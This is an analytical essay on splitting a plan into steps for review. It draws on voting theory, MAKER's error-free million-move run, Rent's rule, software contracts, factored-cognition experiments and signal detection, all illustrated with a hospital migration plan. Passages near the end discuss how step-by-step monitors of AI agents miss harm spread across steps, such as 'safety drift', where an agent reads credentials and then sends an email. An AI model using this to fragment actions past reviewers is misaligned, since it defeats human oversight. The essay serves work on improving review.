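When several people review a plan, they can combine their verdicts in two ways. In the *premise-based procedure*, they vote on each step and approve the plan if every step gets a majority. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, each reviewer judges the whole plan, and the group votes on whether to approve it.

Voting on each part of a plan can give a different result from voting on the whole plan, even if no reviewer changes their mind. Suppose three people review a plan with a medication part and an allergy part. One approves of both parts, another only of the medication part, and the third only of the allergy part. Each part gets two of the three votes, so the plan passes if they vote by part. But it fails if they vote on the whole plan, because two of them think it has a flaw. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Their standard example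 is a committee deciding whether a tenure candidate is excellent at both teaching and research.

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) found that voting on the parts is always more likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, voting on the parts is usually better. *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of the same work, gives formulas for a problem with two parts, assuming each reviewer judges each part correctly with probability p, independently of everything else. The percentages below are calculated from these formulas for three reviewers. The last row also assumes that each part has an even chance of being sound.

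| Chance of the right decision | p = 0.6, vote by part | p = 0.6, vote on whole | p = 0.8, vote by part | p = 0.8, vote on whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts sound | 42.0% | 29.5% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One part flawed | 77.2% | 85.5% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both parts flawed | 87.6% | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Overall | 71.0% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 89.1% |

Voting on the whole plan works slightly better than voting by part with the weaker reviewers, and slightly worse with the stronger ones. The whole-plan vote benefits when a reviewer's mistakes happen to produce the right verdict. For example, a reviewer who wrongly objects to the medication part and overlooks a real flaw in the allergy part still correctly votes to reject the plan. This stops the plan, but the planner may then repair the wrong part.

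For plan review, the rows for flawed plans matter more than the overall figures. Voting on the whole lets fewer flawed plans through in every case, because a plan passes such a vote only if a majority of reviewers approve every part, and then each part also has a majority. The discursive dilemma shows that each part can have a majority even when most reviewers reject the whole. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), concludes that, in general, a vote on the whole wrongly accepts less often and wrongly refuses more often for this kind of problem. A hospital that fears missing a flaw much more than delaying a sound plan might prefer to vote on the whole even with good reviewers.

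That preference causes more sound plans to be rejected as the number of steps grows. List gives the example of someone who is right about each of two premises 65 percent of the time. If both are true, this person will accept both only 42 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). In a large group of such people, a vote on the whole will almost always reject, even when it should accept, while a vote on each premise will almost always be right. With 11 such reviewers, a sound two-part plan would pass 72 percent of the time in a vote by part and 30 percent of the time in a vote on the whole. To approve a sound plan of n steps more often than not, a typical reviewer must be right about each step more than 0.5^(1/n) of the time. That is 95.5 percent for 15 steps, 98.3 percent for 40 and 99.7 percent for 240.

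Voting on the whole plan does much better when people can tell that something is wrong but not where. List describes a board that must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. Each expert may be more likely than not to sense a fault if there is one, yet unlikely to identify the faulty component. Similarly, the hospital's reviewers might notice that the plan exports more prescriptions than it loads and conclude that one of the 15 stages must be losing some, without knowing which.

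Suppose there are 11 reviewers, and each has a 60 percent chance of concluding that the plan has a fault but only a 20 percent chance of blaming the right step. If they vote on the whole plan, a majority will reject it 75 percent of the time. If they vote on each step, a majority will reject the flawed one only 1 percent of the time, because the objections are scattered over many steps. A review tool that collects verdicts only on individual steps would lose nearly all of this information unless it also let reviewers object to the plan as a whole.

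The result of a step-by-step vote can depend on how the plan is divided into steps. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure unstable for this reason. Suppose the hospital needs at least one working backup, and its plan makes one on tape and one online. One reviewer trusts only the tape, another trusts only the online copy, and a third trusts neither. If they vote on each backup separately, both fail two to one. If they vote on whether the plan provides a working backup, it passes two to one, even though no reviewer has changed their opinion.

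Voting on steps also gives people a reason to misrepresent their opinions. In the example with medication and allergies, a reviewer who dislikes the plan because of its allergy part could stop it by voting against the medication part as well. List notes that if everyone cares only about the final decision and votes this way, the two procedures give the same result. Step verdicts would then mislead a hospital that uses them to find what needs repair.

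### A million moves without an error

The best argument for the finest possible split comes from MAKER, a system that carries out steps rather than reviewing them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1 percent of moves wrong would fail, on average, after about 100 moves. MAKER completed all the moves without an error, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

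MAKER splits the task into single moves and calls the model separately for each one. The model receives the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It must return one move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. The model never receives the hundreds of thousands of earlier moves, so a long history cannot distract it.

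The system then asks for the same move several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The chance that the correct answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p = 0.99, the wrong answer wins once in 100 times when k = 1, once in 9,802 when k = 2, once in about 970,000 when k = 3 and once in about 96 million when k = 4. Each additional vote of lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A task a hundred times as long needs a lead about one vote larger. The million-move run used k = 3 because gpt-4.1-mini was wrong far less than 1 percent of the time.

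Before counting votes, MAKER also discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Meyerson and colleagues found that the model was wrong about 10 percent of the time when its answers exceeded roughly 700 tokens, compared with about one time in 1,000 for shorter answers. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but discarding suspect answers had a larger effect on correlated errors. If errors were independent, the model's first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when the system discarded both.

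Some correlation between errors remained. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but if the model had made this mistake more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

### The cost of larger steps in MAKER

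Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, had urged engineers to compare ways of splitting a task by counting the calls to a model, instead of copying the roles in a human team. The MAKER paper does this for steps of any size. With L moves in steps of s, the chance of completing the task without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−L/s),

and the expected cost is about

cLk / (p^(s−1)(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of generating one move. The term p^(s−1) makes large steps expensive. Two answers count as the same only if all their moves match, and a model that is right about each move 99 percent of the time will produce 1,000 correct moves in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. Most attempts are then different from one another, and the system pays for them without getting closer to a decision.

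Meyerson and colleagues conclude that the smallest steps are best, but under their formulas this is not always true of s = 1. The table below is calculated from these formulas and does not come from their paper. It uses p = 0.99, one million moves, and the smallest whole number k that gives at least a 90 percent chance of success.

| Moves per step (s) | Lead needed (k) | Chance of success | Cost, in multiples of c |
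|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.0% | 4.08 million |
| 10 | 3 | 90.2% | 3.35 million |
| 100 | 3 | 99.0% | 8.28 million |
| 1,000 | 2 | 90.3% | 47 billion |

Steps of ten moves take 18 percent less work than single moves. They have a tenth as many chances to fail, so a lead of three votes is just enough to meet the target. Single moves need a lead of four, which takes them well past the target, to 99 percent. If the target were 98 percent, both sizes would need a lead of four, and single moves would take less work, at 4.08 million compared with 4.47 million for steps of ten.

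The formulas also make large steps look better than they are, as Meyerson and colleagues point out. They assume that the correct answer competes with only one wrong answer, an assumption that becomes less realistic as steps grow. An answer with ten moves can go wrong at any of the ten, so there are at least ten possible wrong answers. If each is as likely as the single one in the formula, the chance that one of them wins is roughly ten times as high, which cancels the benefit of having a tenth as many steps, just as in the neutrality result. Steps of ten would again need a lead of four and would cost more than single moves. The small advantage of s = 10 is therefore probably not real, but steps of a few moves don't carry a large penalty either when the model is this accurate. Costs become enormous when steps reach hundreds of moves.

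### From producing steps to reviewing them

MAKER works under conditions that a plan reviewer often lacks. The steps are known in advance because everyone agrees on what counts as one move. The strategy is also known and correct, and it is included in every call to the model. The positions of the disks capture everything the model needs to know about earlier moves, whereas passing on the state of a half-finished hospital migration takes far more work. Errors are also mostly independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by the company behind most of the research, describes MAKER as executing a known plan and leaves planning and verification for future work.

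The arithmetic of voting also applies to review, but the main argument against large steps does not. Two models can write a thousand moves in countless different ways, but two reviewers can only approve or reject them, so their votes match easily at any step size and the term p^(s−1) disappears from the cost. However, voting protects less against mistakes in review, because every reviewer who overlooks a flaw gives the same wrong verdict, "approve," whereas mistaken answers to a long task tend to differ from one another.

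Voting raises the chance of catching a flaw if a typical reviewer catches it more than half the time, and lowers it if they catch it less often. Suppose programmers like those in the text-editor experiment voted independently until one verdict led by three. Their catch rate for inputs in the wrong order would rise from 76 to 97 percent in the small change, but fall from 38 to 19 percent in the large one. Smaller steps could therefore help a panel far more than they help a single reviewer, provided that they bring each reviewer's catch rate above 50 percent.

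Voting would also prevent nearly all false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps, a panel that waits for one verdict to lead by three votes would wrongly reject about one sound step in 970,000. It would almost never stop a sound plan, even one with 240 steps. Each step would need about three reviews, which is practical for automated checkers but would take the hospital's staff 12 hours instead of four.

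All of this again depends on errors being independent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy and distinguishes it from deterministic checks. Repeating a question removes random slips but cannot make up for missing knowledge, such as the right dose, and different models on a panel also share many errors. Before relying on such a panel, the hospital should plant known flaws and measure how often the checkers miss the same ones.

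Discarding suspect answers may also work less well in review. In the Towers of Hanoi, a long answer usually meant confused reasoning about a simple move. But a checker might write a long answer about action 104 because the list of destinations looks incomplete. Discarding that answer could remove the only objection to a real flaw, so passing it to a person would be safer.

The puzzle also differs from the hospital's plan in how verdicts combine. The puzzle is solved if every move follows the strategy, so a million correct verdicts on single moves together give a correct verdict on the whole. But the hospital's reviewers could judge all 240 actions separately, understand correctly what each command does, and still approve a plan that sends every prescription to a pharmacy missing from the directory.

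## How dependencies between steps grow as the steps shrink

Splitting a plan more finely moves dependencies from inside a step, where the reviewer sees both ends, to the boundary between two steps, where the reviewer sees one end at a time. The total number of dependencies stays the same.

### Six dependencies in the hospital's plan

Six of the plan's 240 actions show how this happens. Action 58 fills in the directory. Action 97 exports the old medication lists, 98 converts their drug codes, 103 loads them into the new system, 104 sends active prescriptions to the pharmacy, and 112 compares the old lists with the new ones.

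| Dependency | 15 steps | 40 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 converts the file that 97 exports | inside | inside | crosses |
| 103 loads the file that 98 converts | inside | crosses | crosses |
| 104 sends the prescriptions that 103 loads | inside | inside | crosses |
| 112 checks the lists that 103 loads | inside | crosses | crosses |
| 112 needs the old lists to stay as they were when 97 exported them | inside | crosses | crosses |
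| 104 uses the directory that 58 fills in | crosses | crosses | crosses |
| Number that cross a boundary | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The plan has the same six dependencies in every column. The number that cross a boundary depends on where the boundaries fall as well as how many there are. If each boundary in the 40-step split came one action later, five dependencies would cross instead of four.

Steps can depend on each other in several ways. Data dependencies are the easiest to trace, because a reviewer can search the plan for the name of the exported file. Shared resources such as disk space are harder, because a reviewer can't tell from the description of one copying job which others use the same disk. Steps can also depend on timing, as when the staff must not switch over until the last list has loaded, or on an assumption, such as that every dose in the exported file is in milligrams.

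The hardest dependencies to check are those that require something to stay unchanged. Any of the 14 actions between 97 and 112 could alter the old medication lists, so the reviewer of action 112 needs to know that none of them does.

### Counting the connections

The number of pairs of steps rises quickly as the steps shrink, from 105 for 15 steps to 1,770 for 60 and 28,680 for 240. The number of dependencies rises much more slowly.

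Circuit designers have a formula for a similar problem. In the 1960s, E. F. Rent at IBM noticed that the number of wires leaving a block of a circuit grows as a power of the number of components in the block. Applied to a step of s actions, *Rent's rule* is

T = t·s^r,

where T is the number of connections that leave the step, t is the average number of connections for a single action, and r is the Rent exponent. In circuits, t is typically between 2 and 8 and the exponent between 0.5 and 0.8, according to *VLSI Hypergraph Partitioning with Deep Learning* (2024).

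The exponent r depends on the shape of the network. In a chain, where each action depends only on the one before it, a stretch of any length has one connection at each end, so r = 0. A memory chip is a flat grid. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* explains that the number of wires is proportional to the chip's perimeter and the number of storage bits to its area, so the wire count grows with the square root of the bit count, and r = 1/2. Less regular circuits have higher exponents. In a tangled plan, r would be close to 1, because nearly all of each action's connections would lead out of the step.

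With L/s steps in the plan, the total number of connection ends at boundaries is

(L/s)·t·s^r = tL·s^(r−1).

The table uses t = 4 and adds a split into 60 steps of four actions.

| Steps (n) | Actions per step (s) | Possible pairs of steps | Ends if r = 0 | Ends if r = 1/2 | Ends if r = 0.8 | Ends if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 105 | 60 | 240 | 551 | 960 |
| 40 | 6 | 780 | 160 | 392 | 671 | 960 |
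| 60 | 4 | 1,770 | 240 | 480 | 728 | 960 |
| 240 | 1 | 28,680 | 960 | 960 | 960 | 960 |

If r = 1/2, going from 15 steps to 240 multiplies the possible pairs of steps by 273 but the connection ends by only four, from 240 to 960. Each dependency between two steps has an end in both, so 960 ends correspond to 480 dependencies if none lead outside the plan. The reviewer has fewer ends to check for each verdict, four per step instead of 16, but more in total. If the reviewer took 15 seconds to check each end, this would take one hour of the four-hour review with 15 steps, two hours with 60, and all four with 240, leaving no time to look at the actions themselves.

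The exponent r determines how much a reviewer gains from larger steps. Grouping the actions into 15 steps puts 94 percent of the dependency ends inside steps if r = 0, 75 percent if r = 1/2, 43 percent if r = 0.8 and none if r = 1. When r is close to 1, moving from small steps to medium ones helps little, because the interfaces stay almost as large until most of the plan is in one step.

Rent's rule also becomes less accurate for very large steps. If the hospital's whole plan is treated as one step, the rule gives 62 connections (4 × √240), but the correct number is zero if the plan depends on nothing outside it. *Network architecture of energy landscapes in mesoscopic quantum systems* (2018) notes that the rule overestimates connections when a network has only a few large blocks.

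Nobody appears to have measured r for a written plan, so the value of 1/2 is only an illustration. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (2018) may contain the nearest measurement. It estimates exponents for networks built from scientific manuscripts, and the same method would work for plans. The hospital could draw its dependency graph, have software divide it into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and count the connections that leave each piece. r is the slope of the line when connections per piece are plotted against piece size on logarithmic scales. The result would probably be a little optimistic, because the software looks for cuts that cross few connections, while splitting the work into equal steps in order ignores how many connections are cut.

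### Stating what each step may assume

A reviewer who knows that 480 dependencies cross a boundary still doesn't know whether the two sides fit. Programmers deal with this by writing a *contract* for each part of a program. A contract has a *precondition*, which must be true before the part starts, and a *postcondition*, which the part guarantees when it finishes.

The mathematics comes from Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. In the notation {P} A {Q}, P is the precondition of a piece of work A, and Q is its postcondition. The statement is true if A always finishes in a state where Q holds, provided that it started in a state where P held. Two pieces of work combine by a simple rule:

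if {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q}, then {P} A followed by B {Q}.

One reviewer checks that A guarantees the condition R, and another can assume R while checking B. Neither needs to see the other's part of the plan, but both must use the same R.

In the case of the missing pharmacy, the two reviewers understand R differently. The reviewer of action 58 confirms that the new system will have a directory of places that can receive orders. The reviewer of action 104 assumes that this directory will be complete. Each judges their own action correctly given their understanding of R, but the plan still fails. If someone had written down "the directory includes every place that receives orders today, including the hospital pharmacy," the reviewer of action 58 would have had a specific claim to check.

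A plan with n steps in sequence has n − 1 boundaries and needs a condition at each, so 15 steps need 14 conditions, 40 need 39 and 240 need 239. Some conditions must also hold across many boundaries. The promise about the directory must hold from action 58 to action 104, which spans 46 boundaries when the plan has 240 steps. MAKER avoided this difficulty because the positions of the disks were a short and complete description of everything the next step needed.

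A *frame condition* states what a piece of work may change, and that it changes nothing else. This makes the long-distance promises manageable. If each of the 45 actions between 58 and 104 has one, a reviewer can confirm that the directory still exists by reading their short frame conditions instead of the actions themselves.

When two parts run at the same time, each needs a guarantee about what the other will do. *Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security* (Sison and Murray, 2019) describes a phone with separate modes for work and leisure. One part of its software sends what the user types to the destination for the current mode. If another part changed the mode halfway through, a secret from one mode could end up in the other. The software prevents this with a lock. No part may change the mode without holding the lock, so the part that holds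 it can rely on the others to leave the mode alone. Sison and Murray can then verify each part separately, so the number of situations to consider doesn't grow exponentially.

The hospital could do the same by locking the old medication lists from action 97 to action 112. The reviewer would then have to check the lock but could stop worrying about the 14 actions in between.

Contracts have a weakness in plan review because someone has to write them. If the planner is an AI system that left out the pharmacy in the directory, it may well leave it out of the condition too. The reviewer must therefore judge whether the conditions are strong enough, as well as whether the steps satisfy them.

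### Contracts for 210 functions

Software verification shows how much work it takes to keep many contracts consistent. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes contracts for C programs, which a tool called Frama-C then tries to prove mathematically. The goal is to show that a program will never commit errors such as dividing by zero or using invalid memory.

A C program consists of functions that can call one another. Earlier systems verified a function only after every function it calls, so much of the work had to wait. VERDICT gives each function its own AI agent, and all the agents can start at once. Each agent works from guesses about the contracts of the functions its own function calls. When the real contracts arrive and conflict with the guesses, the agents request changes from one another until the conflicts are resolved.

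Lin and colleagues describe three kinds of conflict, each of which could occur in the hospital's plan. A contract may promise too little, as when action 58 promises only that a directory will exist. It may demand too much, such as requiring the old system to be completely offline before the lists are exported when a lock would be enough. The contract for a larger unit may also omit something its parts need. If the contract for the medication stage doesn't mention the directory, nobody outside the stage knows that action 104 requires a complete one. Adding that requirement puts a new demand on whatever comes before the stage, which can lead to further changes.

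Using Claude Opus 4.5, the system proved all the conditions needed to rule out runtime errors in a program of 20,423 lines and 210 functions in under six hours. An earlier system, Preguss, proved 58 percent of them in about 70 hours.

Lin and colleagues found that coordination used up much of the gain from working in parallel. On a module with call chains ten functions deep, 32 parallel agents finished their first round of work 19 times as fast as agents taking turns, but resolving the conflicts afterwards reduced the overall speedup to a factor of seven. On a program with chains only three deep, the overall speedup was about twelve. These figures fit the pattern in Rent's rule, where the overhead of small pieces depends on how interconnected they are, although the study measured call depth and not an exponent.

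In another test, agents could not ask for changes to other agents' contracts. The share of contract conditions that Frama-C could prove fell from 99.7 to 81 percent on two modules with deep chains, but hardly changed on four programs with shallow chains.

Lin and colleagues say that the right size for an agent's share of the program is an open question. Smaller pieces allow more parallel work and give each agent less to read, while larger pieces need less coordination. They suggest giving each agent a whole group of closely connected functions, but they tested only one function per agent, so their experiments measure the burden of coordination at one size and do not identify the best size. Frama-C also automatically catches every mismatch between formal contracts, whereas a hospital reviewer would compare English sentences and miss some mismatches.

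### Where to cut

Herbert Simon's influential paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains why some systems are easy to divide. It calls a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak but not negligible between them. One example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room soon become equally warm, but the rooms take days to even out. Someone studying one room can therefore ignore the others over a few hours, and over several days needs to know only their average temperatures.

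A nearly decomposable plan has places where a cut crosses few dependencies. Putting a step's boundaries in those places matters more than how many actions the step contains. A step with all sixteen actions of the medication stage may have a smaller interface than one with an arbitrary six. Simon's qualification about weak interactions also matters because they can add up, as the hospital's sixty outages of five minutes each do.

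The order of the work is not necessarily the best guide to where the boundaries should go. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas compared two designs for a small program that produces an index. The first had a module for each stage of processing, such as reading the input, sorting the lines and printing the result. The second hid one design decision inside each module, such as how to store the lines in memory. Changing the storage format would mean changing nearly every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas concluded that it is almost always a mistake to start dividing a program from a flowchart of its processing.

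The hospital's 15 stages follow the order of the work. Following Parnas, the planner could instead group actions that rely on the same decision, such as which places can receive orders. Actions 58 and 104 would then be in the same step, and the reviewer would see the missing pharmacy and the prescriptions together. All six actions from the earlier example would fit into one step, so none of the six dependencies between them would cross a boundary. But the reviewer would have to follow a step whose actions take place days apart, and other dependencies of those actions would cross boundaries instead.

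Hiding decisions inside steps also reduces the work of repairing a plan. If the planner corrects action 58 without changing anything that other steps rely on, the approvals of those steps remain valid. Otherwise, someone must re-review every step that relies on what changed.

Engineers who verify very large programs have decided where to split them in a similar way. *Klever* (Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov, 2023) describes a system for verifying programs such as the Linux operating system, whose core has about 27 million lines of code. No automatic tool can verify that much at once. Splitting the code reduces the computing power needed, but someone then has to model each fragment's environment, which is everything the rest of the program might do to it. An inaccurate model leads to missed faults and false alarms.

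Zakharov and colleagues use logical components as fragments, such as the roughly 5,000 Linux modules that a computer can load separately. In their experience, this is a "golden mean" that gives useful results with a moderate amount of modelling. Their system can also merge a fragment with a library that it uses heavily, which reduces the modelling further. Their experience is limited to one kind of software, and they don't report how many faults they would have found with fragments of other sizes. Still, it suggests that people who have to spend effort on both the inside of a piece and its interface tend to choose a size between the smallest unit and the whole.

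### Can people judge a piece without seeing the whole?

Contracts work well in programs because programmers can state precisely what one part needs from another. The research organization Ought studied whether people can divide less formal thinking in the same way. The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that people can solve complex problems by breaking them into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing about the rest.

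*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers took turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The groups started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four.

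The 41 people in the longest chain made substantial progress, but one incorrect line of code survived to the end because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled that on some problems, just reading the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same person made the most progress when the notes named a clear next task that nearly had a contract and did not require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

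Goldhaber and Evans warn against strong conclusions. The players had little practice, many problems received only a few turns, and the experiment did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone. The players also had to solve the problems, which is harder than reviewing a finished solution.

Ought (2020) ran an experiment closer to plan review, using arguments about film reviews. One person read a whole review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review then each saw one step of the argument. The claim passed only if every step did, just as a plan might be approved only if all its steps pass.

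Judges who saw only the claim could do no better than chance. The procedure judged 65 percent of the claims correctly when all the evidence was in one step, and 69 percent when arguments averaged 4.2 steps. Ought chose a separate passing threshold for each format after seeing the results, and did not find a significant difference between one step and several. The results also depended on the threshold, and a different one lowered accuracy on the longer arguments to 59 percent.

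At one setting, nine false claims passed. One stated that a film was about high-school activists, based on quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats." The critic meant that they were immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one was a college graduate. This context was scattered over the review and didn't fit into a short quotation, so the judge never saw it. In eight of the nine cases, judges also failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. A reviewer who sees only one step of the hospital's plan has the same difficulty noticing what is missing from the directory.

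*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels. A model based on GPT-3 summarized short passages, then combined groups of summaries into shorter ones until it had a summary of the book. People judged each summary only against the text or summaries it came from, so they could supervise the work without reading the book. Having to read the book would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

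Readers of the complete books gave more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries a score of six out of seven, which some human summaries also received. But the model's average was well below the human average. Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the individual steps that produced them, because errors on short passages carried through to the end.

Splitting books into passages directly caused some errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such mistakes by giving the model its summaries of earlier passages, but a summary helps only if it includes the detail that matters later.

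These experiments are partly out of date. The GPT-3 models could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, while current models can read an entire novel, so nobody has to cut up a book to get a summary. Human reviewers' limits have not changed in the same way. The newer work on VERDICT also adds a way to ask for missing information, which Ought's judges lacked. A judge who wondered how old the "kids" were could not ask anyone who had read the review.

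### The dispute over problem factorization

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, considers results like those of the relay unsurprising. He criticizes proposals to make AI systems trustworthy by dividing hard problems among many human-like workers. In the best known proposal, Paul Christiano's HCH, a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Wentworth compares this to an infinite bureaucracy.

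Wentworth's main argument is that the world already contains a huge amount of evidence that intellectual work is difficult to divide. Companies have strong reasons to divide it efficiently, and most of their employees are honestly trying to help, yet it remains difficult. For example, a business owner knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects them to usually produce a worse contract than one person who knows both. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets show that some problems divide well. But a general method has to work on every part of a problem, so it fails if people cannot divide even one part without losing something crucial. He also says he deliberately wrote the criticism as a one-sided statement of his intuitions.

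Wei Dai, another researcher, replied that economists usually explain the inefficiency of organizations by the conflicting interests of the people in them, and that copies of one person or one AI system would not have that problem. Wentworth answered that he had worked in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same goals but still had plenty of coordination problems. People who share goals still need to find out what others require and what it costs.

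Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, raised a different objection. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so elaborate procedures become expensive as it grows. If every worker is a copy of one AI system, the developers can work out a detailed procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth agreed that this could make a real difference, but thought that researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.

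Shah also predicted, before anyone had played the relay, that it would go badly. He estimated that passing a hard problem along in ten-minute turns would take more than 50 times as long as solving it alone, because explaining things to the next person takes so much of each turn. He would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with somewhat harder problems. The disagreement is therefore partly about granularity, since the fixed time needed to understand the context ruins a ten-minute task but may be tolerable in a longer one.

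An engineer who joined the discussion described another drawback. On his teams, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone reconsidered what the customer needed. Ten people could design a better product than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. He said a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

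This is a stronger objection to dividing up the writing of a plan than to dividing up its review, because a designer has to find the better algorithm. The hospital's reviewer of action 104 doesn't have to think of a better way to route prescriptions, but does have to recognize that the action needs a complete directory and be able to find out whether action 58 provides one.

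## Flaws that are spread over many steps

Good contracts would help the hospital's reviewers catch the missing pharmacy, but not the 60 five-minute outages that together exceed the hospital's four-hour limit. The 60 actions don't depend on each other, so a reviewer could check every interface and still miss the problem.

Suppose the outages come at regular intervals, one in every four actions. A step of 16 actions then contains 20 minutes of outage, and a step of six contains five or ten. Even if the hospital cuts the plan in half, each half has 150 minutes, which is under the limit of 240. A reviewer can find the problem only by looking at the whole plan or adding up the minutes.

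Small risks add up in the same way. If each of the 240 actions has an independent 0.1 percent chance of corrupting some records, the chance that at least one does is 21 percent. A reviewer might reasonably accept the risk of each action without ever agreeing to the combined risk.

A plan's purpose can also shift gradually. The hospital's plan might aim at first to move every patient's records. A later action limits this to active patients, another counts only patients seen in the last ten years as active, and another leaves out scanned letters. If 12 such changes each keep 97 percent of what the previous version covered, the final version covers 69 percent of the original. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it will see a 3 percent loss each time.

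Research on AI agents has begun to describe similar problems. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the term "safety drift" for a series of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together have an unsafe outcome. Its example, in which an agent reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email, is closer to the missing pharmacy than to the outage, because the harm comes from one connection between two actions. *TRACE* (2026) is closer to the outage. It describes the main difficulty in judging long runs as having to keep and combine scattered evidence as well as spot a bad turn.

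### Dividing a signal among 36 steps

Signal detection theory, used in the earlier example of rare flaws, also shows how much accuracy a reviewer loses by judging a spread flaw in pieces. Suppose the random noise in the reviewer's suspicion has a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer raises an alarm when suspicion exceeds 3. A flaw of size 6 raises average suspicion from 0 to 6. A reviewer who judges the whole plan at once will catch the flaw 99.9 percent of the time and raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of sound plans.

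If the same flaw is spread evenly over 36 steps, and the reviewer judges each one with the same noise and threshold, each step adds only 1/6 to the reviewer's suspicion. This raises the chance of an alarm on any one step from 0.13 to 0.23 percent. The chance of at least one alarm in 36 steps is then about 8 percent for the flawed plan, compared with about 5 percent for a sound one. The reviewer can barely tell the two plans apart, though it could do so with near certainty before the flaw was spread out.

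Part of the loss comes from turning each score into a yes or no. A step with a suspicion score of 2.5 gets the same approval as one with −1, so nobody notices that the scores are slightly high on average. *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, a study of perception, calls this way of combining separate detections "probability summation" and notes that it gives only weak gains.

The hospital could instead add up the 36 scores. Their total averages 6 for the flawed plan and 0 for a sound one, but the noise also grows, to √36 = 6. The signal is therefore

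6/√36 = 1

in units of the new noise. With the same 5 percent rate of false alarms as before, the total reveals the flaw 25 percent of the time. That is three times as often as the separate verdicts, but still far from 99.9 percent.

Reviewers who don't like giving numerical scores could say whether each step seems more suspicious than a typical one. They would say yes to about 18 of the 36 steps in a sound plan and 20.4 in the flawed one, with a standard deviation of 3. Counting these answers gives a signal of 0.8, nearly as strong as the signal from adding exact scores. Recording only strong suspicions loses much more information.

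However, adding scores is a poor way to find a flaw in a single step. If the whole flaw of size 6 were in one of the 36 steps, the reviewer of that step would catch it 99.9 percent of the time, while the total would still have a signal of only 1. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) worked out when each approach is best for a very large number of measurements. Pooling all the measurements is essentially optimal if the number with a real effect is at least about the square root of the total. Looking for the single largest measurement is optimal if that number is below about the fourth root. For 240 actions, these limits would be roughly 15 and four, though the theory is only approximate for so few. Adding scores is therefore the better way to find the outage, with its 60 actions, and separate verdicts are better for finding the wrong opioid setting.

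### When small steps are easier to judge

The example assumes that judging a small step is as noisy as judging the whole plan. This assumption strongly favors whole-plan review, and it is often wrong. If a reviewer makes small independent errors about each action, the variances add, so the noise grows with the square root of the number of actions. It could grow even faster if long steps overload the reviewer.

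In the table, the noise is fixed at 1 for the whole plan and can be smaller for each of the 36 steps. The reviewer raises an alarm on a step when suspicion exceeds three times that step's noise. Both methods raise a false alarm on about 5 percent of sound plans.

| How noise changes with step size | Noise per step | Flaw caught by separate verdicts | Signal after adding scores | Flaw caught by adding scores |
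|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every size | 1 | 8% | 1 | 25% |
| Grows with the fourth root of size | 0.41 | 16% | 2.4 | 78% |
| Grows with the square root of size | 0.17 | 56% | 6 | Over 99.9% |
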